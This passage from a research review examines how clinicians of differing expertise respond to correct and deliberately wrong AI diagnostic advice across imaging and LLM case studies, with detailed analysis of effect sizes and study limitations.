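Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and that software detects 91.2% of these patients and wrongly flags 16.5% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag about 18 with an aneurysm and 162 without one. If residents in a clinic behaved as they did in the experiment, the software would help them find roughly six more aneurysms but would also lead to about 65 more follow-up MRIs. The readers thought that missing an aneurysm was much worse than raising a false alarm. But residents who saw nine false marks for every true one would probably learn to take the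 marks less seriously, so the experiment is a poor guide to what they would do after a year.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Researchers had previously planted errors in suggestions about other kinds of medical image. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues used an image-recognition network that gave a probability for each of seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion. People diagnosed a lesion, saw the probabilities and then diagnosed it again. To create faulty advice, the researchers took lesions that the network had diagnosed correctly and rearranged its probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis.

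The test of faulty advice involved 155 people, from beginners to those with more than ten years' experience. With the network's real output, the median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points between the first answer and the second. With the faulty output, it fell by 6.3 points. Every experience group was susceptible to the faulty output, though the most experienced group had only 14 people.

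The 6.3-point loss is measured against people's own earlier answers to the same images, so it is a direct measure of harm. It is far smaller than the gaps of 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the difference in size is a reason not to treat those gaps as the amount of harm done. People who have already committed to an answer may also be harder to sway.

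A larger group of 302 people, working with the network's genuine output, gave some clues about how experts resist its suggestions. Experts changed 14.7% of their first diagnoses, compared with 26.0% for the least experienced. When the network disagreed with them, experts gave way 29.8% of the time if they had been confident and 53.9% if not. (Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that person's average.) The least experienced people tended to give way even when they were confident. Experts gained nothing from the network on diagnoses they were sure of, and Tschandl and colleagues suggest ignoring it in those cases. That rule would protect an expert from the network's errors on familiar lesions but not on puzzling ones.

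In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues compared specialists with other doctors, using a much larger sample than the mammography or aneurysm study. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of them. The researchers chose those two at random, so the same X-ray came with right advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others. Differences in difficulty between X-rays therefore can't explain the results, though they might in the mammography study.

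Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. The rest of each group rejected one of the two, so radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 38%.

Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 38 points more accurate. Adding these gaps to the rates above puts accuracy with right advice at about 90% for radiologists and 75% for the other doctors. So radiologists rejected about 10% of the good advice, and the other doctors about 25%. In this experiment, doctors who knew more about X-rays were less likely to accept bad advice and also less likely to reject good advice.

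The similar gaps of 40 and 38 points don't show that wrong advice harmed both groups equally. There was no unaided reading, so each gap again combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad. The scoring is also lenient, because any doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit for a right answer, even if the diagnosis they offered instead was also wrong. This inflates both groups' scores, probably more for the non-radiologists, who would have had more trouble finding the true diagnosis.

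Years of practice made less difference than specialty. Radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall, but nothing Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of practice, significantly predicted which radiologists would follow bad advice. Some radiologists with good overall scores accepted both wrong diagnoses.

All the advice in this experiment came from human experts, but half was labeled as coming from an AI system and half as coming from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, yet the label did not significantly affect their accuracy. Experts who say they distrust AI may therefore follow its advice as readily as a colleague's. The result also suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a more general tendency to follow advice.

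### How doctors weigh the machine's judgement against their own

These experiments recorded readers' answers but not how they reached them. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked doctors to think aloud as they decided whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes it hard to breathe. Each doctor diagnosed one patient from a CT scan alone, then two more using a scan, a table of lung measurements and a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system with 90% accuracy. One recommendation was right and the other was wrong.

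| Participants | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 medical students | 80.8% | 87.0% | 45.8% |
| 21 doctors with up to a year in clinics | 71.4% | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| 12 experienced radiologists | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

Wrong advice hurt the students most. The junior doctors lost about six points and the experienced radiologists about 17, but 17 points in a group of 12 is only two people, and the radiologists' results did not differ significantly from those of the less experienced participants as a whole. Correct advice did not help the radiologists, who ignored it more often than the others did. This is the opposite of what happened with chest X-rays, but this sample was less than a tenth as large.

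The layout of the experiment may explain part of this result. Eight of the 12 radiologists studied the patient's data before the recommendation appeared, while the students and junior doctors in the table saw everything at once. People ignored the AI more often when they had made their own assessment first, whatever their experience. The condition without advice was also an imperfect baseline, because it left out the table of measurements, which pointed to the right diagnosis. Doctors given those measurements without the wrong advice might have done better than the first column shows, which would mean the advice did more harm than it appears.

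The transcripts are more useful than the percentages because they show how doctors responded when the recommendation contradicted their first impression. Some accepted it because they doubted themselves, or ignored it because they doubted the machine, without looking at the patient's data again. Others went back to the data but either retraced only their own reasoning or looked only for reasons why the machine might have been right or wrong. The doctors who typically reached the right answer re-examined both their own reasoning and the machine's recommendation.

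Students and junior doctors sometimes based their first impression on the recommendation itself, so they never noticed a conflict. None of the experienced radiologists did this. Their typical mistake was to form their own view first and then look for a diagnosis that fit both it and the system's recommendation. One less experienced participant made this mistake when he listed several signs of COPD, noticed that the system recommended "no COPD", and settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that can be part of COPD. He had seen the evidence and explained it away, which is the strong form of automation bias.

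Jussupow and colleagues analysed how 44 students and junior doctors responded to wrong advice. Of these, 36 began with the right diagnosis but only 24 finished with it, so at least 12 gave up a correct diagnosis. Their relative self-reliance (RSR) was therefore at most two-thirds.

### What planted errors exaggerate and what they hide

In all of these experiments, wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be in a good system. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set, a quarter of the chest X-rays and half of the COPD cases that came with advice. Half of the brain scans had a false mark. Using the readers' overall error rates to forecast results in a hospital would therefore overestimate both the harm and the effect of experience on the total. Dratsch's figures imply that, with wrong suggestions for 30% of mammograms, very experienced radiologists would be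 right 71% of the time and beginners 62%. If they behaved the same way but only 3% of mammograms had wrong suggestions, the figures would be 81% and 78%.

People may check less, though, when a system is seldom wrong, as the recruiters with more accurate AI seem to have done. A study with frequent errors can therefore make readers look better at catching each error than they would be at work.

Researchers also tried to win their readers' trust. The mammography readers began with ten correct suggestions in a row, the aneurysm readers saw five correct examples, and Gaube and colleagues told doctors that the adviser performed as well as experts. Such trust is reasonable for a system that is nearly always right, but these systems were not, so the experiments probably exaggerate how often readers would follow such poor systems without this encouragement.

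Planted errors on easy images can exaggerate both the harm that bad advice does and the protection that expertise gives. A random wrong diagnosis, like those given for the skin lesions, may be so implausible that an expert spots it at once, whereas a real system tends to confuse conditions that look alike. The network had also correctly diagnosed the skin lesions shown with faulty advice, and two specialists had picked the COPD patients as clear-cut cases. When a real system fails on images that are hard for people too, experts have less accuracy to lose and less knowledge to help them reject bad advice.

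Kim and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using real mistakes, but they included only false alarms. Their readers largely assumed that the software would not miss an aneurysm, and the study did not test what would happen if it did. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of errors, but experiments that use only false alarms may omit the more dangerous kind of mistake.

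Small samples make the results unreliable, though not biased in a particular direction, and make it easy to mistake "no significant effect" for "no effect". Samples of three neuroradiologists and five veteran mammogram readers can show that some experts resist bad suggestions, but not that experts in general do. By comparison, one study of a real imaging system had 140 radiologists.

Finally, no patient's treatment depended on these answers. That may have made some readers careless, especially the doctors who did Gaube's online task in 10 to 15 minutes for a place in a raffle, and carelessness would exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. Other readers may have been more careful than usual. Kim and colleagues suspect this of their own readers, who were explicitly told to look for aneurysms and didn't have a normal day's workload. Two of the radiologists also said that at work they would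 feel obliged to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, in case of legal trouble, so an expert can recognize a false alarm and still send the patient for another scan.

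## Clinicians working with the mistakes of real imaging systems

Studies of working systems avoid some of the problems with planted errors because the systems make the mistakes themselves. These mistakes often occur on images that people also find hard, though some systems fail on images that people find easier. The advice is usually right, so these studies can also show what clinicians lose by rejecting it.

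### Chest X-rays read with a real network

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. They read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford, with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without predictions from CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. Both the network and the radiologists gave a probability that each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, was present. The radiologists saw the network's output for 50 example patients before they began.

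No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the standard. By that standard, the network was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the network's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the network's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

An average effect of zero can include large gains for some readers and large losses for others. In 2024, the same four researchers and two colleagues published an analysis of who gained and who lost, covering 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. One group of 107 radiologists read 60 cases each, half of them with AI, and never saw a case twice. The other 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases in four sessions at least two weeks apart and saw each case both with and without AI.

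The analysis measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the specialists put the chance of an enlarged heart at 80 and the radiologist said 65, the error was 15. The effect of AI on a radiologist was their average error without it minus their average error with it, so a positive number means AI helped. The cases read with AI were chosen at random, so differences in difficulty should even out.

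These effects ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. They are small partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and radiologists' average errors without AI were only about 6 to 14 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

The researchers then used three facts about each radiologist to predict who would gain: whether they had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. They fitted a prediction rule to half of the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey, tested it on the other half, and swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. With a perfect rule, the two groups' improvements would have differed by 0.83 points. None of the three facts predicted who gained on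 its own either.

### Did weaker readers gain more?

In a simple analysis of these data, luck made AI appear to help weaker radiologists most, as many people expect. For each extra point of error a radiologist made without AI, having it seemed to reduce her error by about 0.36 points. Suppose a radiologist whose true average error is 10 has an unlucky run of unaided cases and scores 12. If her luck is normal when she uses AI, she scores 10, and the AI seems to have helped by two points when it did nothing. A radiologist with a lucky unaided run will seem to have been harmed by AI for the same reason.

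To remove the illusion, the researchers measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. The link between lower skill and greater benefit from AI was then no longer statistically significant, either overall or for any single finding after correcting for testing 15 of them. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally stayed more accurate with it, so skill still protected patients from errors overall, but it did not predict which radiologists AI would help.

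The question isn't fully settled. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 reanalysis of the same experiment, covering 68 radiologists. Those who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI, as did those with less unaided ability. Knowing when one is likely to be wrong is a different skill from reading X-rays well, and it may be more useful for deciding when to follow AI advice.

### What the network's errors did

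The quality of the network's prediction made a much clearer difference than anything about the radiologist.

| Distance between the network's probability and the specialists' | Average effect on the radiologist's error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points worse |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points worse |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points worse |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points worse |

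The first row covers roughly four-fifths of assessments and the last row about one in 600, so small gains on many good predictions nearly cancelled larger losses on fewer bad ones. All the errors in the last row were false alarms, in which the network gave a very high probability to something the specialists thought was almost certainly absent. Predictions that were too high generally did more damage than predictions that were too low by the same amount.

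These losses come from comparing readings with and without AI, so hard cases alone don't explain them. But something about the images on which the network made its worst errors may also have made radiologists easier to mislead. The trend was also unclear on another measure, which depends only on how well readers rank patients with a finding above those without it.

Agarwal and colleagues offer an explanation of how readers can give the network too little weight and still be misled by it. They describe a radiologist's final judgement with an equation in log odds, where the odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

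Final log odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reader would have b and d both equal to 1 and would count as evidence only what the network added to their own reading. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave far more weight to their own opinion than to the network's prediction. They also treated that prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

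Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding, a radiologist puts its probability at 10%, and the network says 40%. Because 40% is above the 20% base rate, the prediction looks like new evidence for the finding, and the equation raises the radiologist's estimate to about 16%. But the network may be reacting to the same faint shadow that she has already dismissed. For such intermediate predictions, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when an ideal reader would have lowered them. AI therefore did harm when the network was unsure, and when radiologists had been confident, and usually right, that the finding was absent.

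Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists can't learn to avoid this, it is better to give most cases either to the network alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

### Why seniority protected readers elsewhere

In the experiments with planted errors, very experienced mammogram readers and neuroradiologists resisted bad suggestions better than their juniors did. The chest X-ray results don't contradict this, because their comparisons by experience pool good and bad predictions. If a system is wrong on 10% of images, for example, its bad advice might lower a junior reader's accuracy by 30 points and a senior reader's by 12, while its good advice raises the junior's by five points and the senior's by three. Both readers would then gain 1.5 points on average, and that average would hide how much better the senior reader resisted the bad advice.

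The experiments also differed in whom they compared. The chest X-ray readers were all working radiologists, grouped by whether they had more or less than six years of experience. In the brain-scan experiment, the least experienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. Much of the protection may come from the first years of training, and if so, a comparison among qualified doctors would miss it.

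The 2024 analysis also doesn't prove that experience has no effect. The gains of 0.07 and 0.09 points each have a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true difference between the two groups could be a sizeable fraction of the 0.83 points that a perfect rule would have found. The safer conclusion is that a hospital can't tell from a radiologist's years of service whether AI will help them.

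### Students and qualified radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did separate correct AI advice from incorrect advice. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones whether X-rays of arms and hands were abnormal. They assigned each participant three examinations from a set of 21. Participants answered first without AI, then after seeing a heat map of the areas that had influenced the network, and finally after seeing the network's classification and its confidence level.

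The network had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right before seeing its output | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| AI wrong: right afterwards | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| AI right: right before seeing its output | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| AI right: right afterwards | 57.3% | 65.2% |

When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3, or about 16% and 6% of their starting accuracy. The radiographers were therefore more accurate than the students when given bad advice, and also lost less accuracy because of it. They still benefited from good advice, which raised their accuracy by 14.7 points and the students' by 13.0.

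The evidence for a difference in harm is weak, though. The percentages are averages across examinations, some of which had few answers. When all the answers are pooled, the falls are about six points for students and four for radiographers. The final figures for wrong advice come from only 53 student answers and 39 radiographer answers, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. About 43% of participants took the test on a mobile phone, which may help explain why students were right only about half the time on a yes-or-no question.

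There is firmer evidence that students changed their minds more often than radiographers. Students reported doing so after 32.7% of the network's verdicts, compared with 19.3% for radiographers.

Before seeing any AI output, both groups had also been more accurate on the examinations the network got wrong than on those it got right, so its errors were not concentrated in the cases people found hardest. The network was trained on one collection of images and tested on another, and a network that fails because an image is unfamiliar may misclassify an abnormality that a person can see easily.

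### When professors refuse a correction

The radiographers used a poor system. With a good one, rejecting its advice leads to more errors than following it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had three professors of ear medicine, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnose 100 images of eardrums. The main task was to choose between chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images with suggestions from a neural network, which were right for 95 of the 100.

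The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's counts but do not appear in the paper. Some of their values are ranges because the counts leave a few answers unclear.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it conflicted with their first one | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
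| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Refused a correction, when first wrong and the AI right | 21–24% | 6–10% | 15–18% |
| Right with AI on the five images it got wrong | 73% | 56–68% | 32–40% |

Across all three groups, the final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where clinicians accepted a conflicting suggestion from the network and in 31.7% of those where they rejected one. Professors who rejected the network's diagnosis were right far more often than junior residents who did so, and professors did best on the five images that the network got wrong. But those five images accounted for only 15 of the professors' diagnoses. The other 285 were of the 95 images that the network got right, where rejecting its advice could lead them into error. The professors scored almost 14 points higher than the senior residents without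 the network, but lower than them with it.

Refusals explain only about half of the professors' errors on the images the network got right. In the rest, a professor had first given the right diagnosis but chose a different one three months later, despite seeing that the network agreed with the first. Yi and colleagues attribute these reversals to people's normal inconsistency between readings. Pride or distrust therefore doesn't explain the whole gap between the professors and the network.

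There were only three professors, so one stubborn person could have shifted these figures a good deal. Everyone read the images without AI first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The images were easier than those in a clinic, because the researchers kept only those that two specialists had agreed on. The clinicians spent a median of three seconds per image both with and without AI, which left little time to weigh the AI's output against their own judgment.

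### Experts and the gullet

Endoscopists did much worse at accepting corrections in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed how four experts and 18 other endoscopists judged videos of the condition with and without a system that highlights suspicious areas. The non-experts were also experienced, with an average of ten years in practice compared with the experts' 15.

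The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions, one without AI and one with it. The system alone was right in 85% of the pairs. The counts are detailed enough to calculate relative self-reliance (RSR) and relative AI reliance (RAIR).

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 71% | 68% |
| Right with AI | 74% | 75% |
| Switched to the right answer when first wrong and the AI right (RAIR) | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
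| Kept the right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 37 of 52 (71%) |
| Right without AI, on cases the AI got wrong | 18 of 42 (43%) | 52 of 112 (46%) |
| Right without AI, on cases the AI got right | 183 of 240 (76%) | 457 of 640 (71%) |

Here the system's mistakes did cluster on cases that were hard for people. Without AI, experts were right 76% of the time on cases the system got right, but only 43% of the time on cases it got wrong. On the cases it got wrong, experts did no better than non-experts and were no better at keeping a correct answer. By these measures, expertise gave no visible protection from the system's errors.

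Experts accepted corrections from the system less often than non-experts did, though the ten-point gap could easily be chance. In both groups, rejecting the system's correct diagnoses led to more errors than accepting its wrong ones. Experts ended up wrong 41 times because they kept a wrong diagnosis when the system had the right one, and five times because they gave up a right diagnosis for the system's wrong one. For non-experts, the counts were 113 and 15. Training that taught these doctors only to be more suspicious of AI would address the less common kind of error and probably make the more common kind worse.

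Roser and colleagues argue that experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the system, and report a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.042). That test compares only the answers people changed when the system was right. Five of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, compared with six of the non-experts' 76. Those five changes by experts came from four people, which is weak evidence for a claim about experts. In all five, the expert abandoned a right answer that the system shared, which could be the same inconsistency that Yi and colleagues saw rather than an aversion to algorithms.

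The experts rated the software easier to use than the non-experts did (86 out of 100, compared with 74). They were also more confident in their diagnoses, whether or not the system was right. When the researchers asked examiners why they had disregarded its advice, many could give no specific reason and said that it "did not feel right".

### An older finding from mammography

Povyakalo and colleagues studied mammography software that was much older than these networks and seemed to hinder the best readers. They scored each reader by adding the share of cancers the reader caught without the software to the share of healthy women the reader cleared, then subtracting one. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1. They called a cancer difficult if many readers had missed it without help.

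For the 44 lower-scoring readers, the software raised the chance of catching one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six highest-scoring readers, it lowered the chance of catching one of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, or about two cancers per reader. The software had not marked most of the difficult cancers. A plausible explanation is that strong readers who would normally have searched the whole image were reassured by the absence of a mark, which would be an error of omission.

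However, choosing the best readers by their unaided scores on the same images can create the illusion that the chest X-ray researchers worked to remove. Six readers who scored highest partly by luck would tend to do worse the second time, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely to matter much, because readers' overall scores were not significantly related to how many cancers they caught. But they did not measure skill and harm on separate images, and the study that first collected the data had found no sign that the software affected more and less able readers differently. The result is better treated as a warning that such harm can happen than as an estimate of how often it does.

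That software could only point at part of an image. A large language model (LLM) can also generate a rationale for its diagnosis, which gives experts more to check but can also persuade novices. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a South Korean study in which ten readers judged 100 chest-imaging cases with advice from more and less accurate LLM set-ups. The researchers suggest that expertise "may serve as a safeguard against persuasive but incorrect rationales", though ten readers are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

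### Counting the studies

For *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published between June 2013 and May 2025 in which at least 30 clinicians used AI advice. They found 45, of which 34 examined expertise. The studies measured different things, so the counts below do not add up to 34.

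| What the studies compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Gain in performance from AI | Similar for experts and non-experts in 9; larger for non-experts in 6; larger for experts in 2 |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | Experts agreed less often in 5; no clear relationship in 5 |
| Trust in the AI, or belief that it helps | Lower among experts in 4; no relationship in 1 |
| Following wrong advice | Experts less likely to follow it in 2 |

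Jackson and colleagues suggest that the results on performance may be mixed because experts tend to accept less advice, which can help or hurt them depending on how accurate they are compared with the system. The professors of ear medicine fit this account well, since they were less accurate than the network and refused more of its corrections than the residents did. Jackson and colleagues add that lower trust may be sensible for experts as a group without helping on any particular case, because clinicians at every level often failed to tell right advice from wrong.

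The tally counts every study equally, so the analysis of 140 radiologists, one of the nine that found similar gains, counts no more than a study with 30 participants. A study may also have been counted as "similar" only because it was too small to detect a difference. And the tally doesn't measure how large the differences were, so six small advantages for non-experts would count the same as six large ones.

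The definition of an expert and the accuracy of the AI varied from study to study. In 12 of the 45 studies, the researchers had made up the AI's advice, and only two studies took place in real clinical work. The minimum of 30 participants also excluded small studies, such as those of mammograms and brain scans with planted errors, in which experience had seemed to protect readers.

Most of the performance results average over good and bad advice, so they can't show whether experts resist bad advice. Only two of the 34 studies address that question directly. In one, the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses.

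## Doctors given flawed advice on written cases

Unlike a mark on a scan, an LLM's answer to a written case usually includes supporting findings, alternative diagnoses and tests to order next. Much of this can be correct even when the main diagnosis is wrong.

Suppose a woman becomes short of breath five days after a knee operation, and an LLM suggests pneumonia, citing her cough, her mild fever and a shadow on her chest X-ray. All three are in her notes and occur in pneumonia. They can also occur when a clot blocks an artery in the lung, which is more likely after an operation. The answer doesn't mention the operation, so a doctor could check every line of it and still miss the clot.

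According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent, confident text could plausibly make automation bias worse, but none of the studies the review identified tested this directly.

### Forty-four doctors trained in AI literacy

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave the doctors 75 minutes and let them consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

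The researchers offered 22 of the doctors recommendations that contained errors in three of the six cases, and offered the other 22 the recommendations without those errors. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. The doctors could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

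Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to an earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their leading diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
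|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between the groups other than the advice. With only 22 doctors in each group, random assignment can easily put slightly stronger doctors in one of them. If the doctors given flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others had everyone seen the same advice, a true loss of 14.0 points would appear as a raw gap of 11.6. The adjustment widened the gap, so the flawed-advice group seems to have had a small advantage. Each figure is well within the other's margin of error, and both support the same conclusion.

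These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the cases that contained them by about 23 points, or 28 after adjustment. Doctors in the flawed-advice group would then have scored about 62% on those cases. The errors can't have misled doctors who never looked at the recommendations, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

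The trial had no group working without AI, so it is less clear how those doctors would have done without it. In a similar trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Pakistani doctors with AI training scored 42.6% using conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also consult an LLM. The cases in that trial may have been harder. But if doctors without AI would have scored anywhere near 43% on the cases used by Qazi and colleagues, even the flawed recommendations raised their scores overall. The grading gave credit for relevant findings and sensible next steps, which a recommendation with a serious error can still supply, so a doctor could score higher and still give the wrong diagnosis.

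Every participant in both trials had AI-literacy training, so neither trial can show whether the training protected anyone. The trial with planted errors shows only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm. In the other trial, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so the doctors also failed to make full use of good advice.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take a course or not, then give both groups the same mix of sound and flawed advice. The BCG experiment did part of this by giving some consultants a half-hour overview of prompting. They were no better at avoiding GPT-4's error than consultants who didn't get the overview.

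### A warning beside the advice

Training relies on doctors remembering to be sceptical at the right moment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, would test an on-screen reminder instead. The registry entry describes the plan but reports no results. Fifty doctors with at least ten hours of LLM training would each judge six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations would be deliberately flawed. Half of the doctors would also see the reminder, a two-part nudge.

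The first part shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. The second is a coloured signal for each recommendation, based on the average confidence that three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) report in it. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

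The signals are as much a second AI opinion as a nudge, and testing them on planted errors may overstate how well they work. An LLM can probably recognise many errors that a researcher has inserted into another model's answer, but it may be much worse at recognising a mistake it would have made itself. One of the three raters is the same model that gives the advice. Red signals on sound recommendations could also lead doctors to reject good advice, which the researchers can check for using the three cases without errors.

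The plan includes an analysis of whether the nudge works differently for doctors with more experience. With about 25 doctors in each group, it could detect only a very large difference. It also would not test whether experienced doctors are better at resisting flawed advice without the nudge. The group that doesn't get the nudge could provide some evidence on that, but only from about 25 doctors.

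### When the system shows its reasons

Doctors might catch more errors if they could see what a recommendation was based on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an earlier test of this idea, published in 2023 by Jabbour and colleagues. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was to be the cause.

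Each participant judged two cases without AI, then three with an ordinary model and three with a systematically biased model. One biased model, for instance, used low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Half the participants also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Change from accuracy without AI | No explanation | With explanation |
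|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points better | 4.4 points better |
| Biased model | 11.3 points worse | 9.1 points worse |

The explanations showed that the biased models were using the wrong information, yet clinicians who saw the explanations still did much worse than they had without AI. The explanations may have reduced the harm a little, with an estimated benefit of 2.3 points and a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

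Unlike the trial in Pakistan, this experiment measured doctors' accuracy without AI, so the 11.3 points are a more direct estimate of the harm. On these figures, a model without explanations would lower doctors' accuracy overall if it were biased in more than about a fifth of cases.

Highlights on an X-ray can let a doctor see that the model has used irrelevant information, but written evidence can make a wrong answer look better founded than it is. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM system called CORA, which searches medical texts and cites passages to support its answers. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and gave a final answer.

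The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can also be split by whether CORA was right or wrong on each question.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Doctor right afterwards | 90% | 34% |

CORA's mistakes clustered on questions that the doctors also found hard, and its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by another 18 points. When doctors started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer about 64% of the time (relative self-reliance, or RSR). When they started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to its answer about as often (relative AI reliance, or RAIR). But because CORA was right so often, doctors rejected its right answer and stayed wrong 61 times, and gave up a right answer for its wrong one 17 times. CORA alone would have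 been right 87.5% of the time, about five points more often than the doctors who used it.

Doctors were more likely to change their answer when they thought a cited passage supported CORA's. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had first been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When CORA was right, doctors who had first been wrong accepted the correction in 77% of cases if they saw a supportive passage and 34% if they did not.

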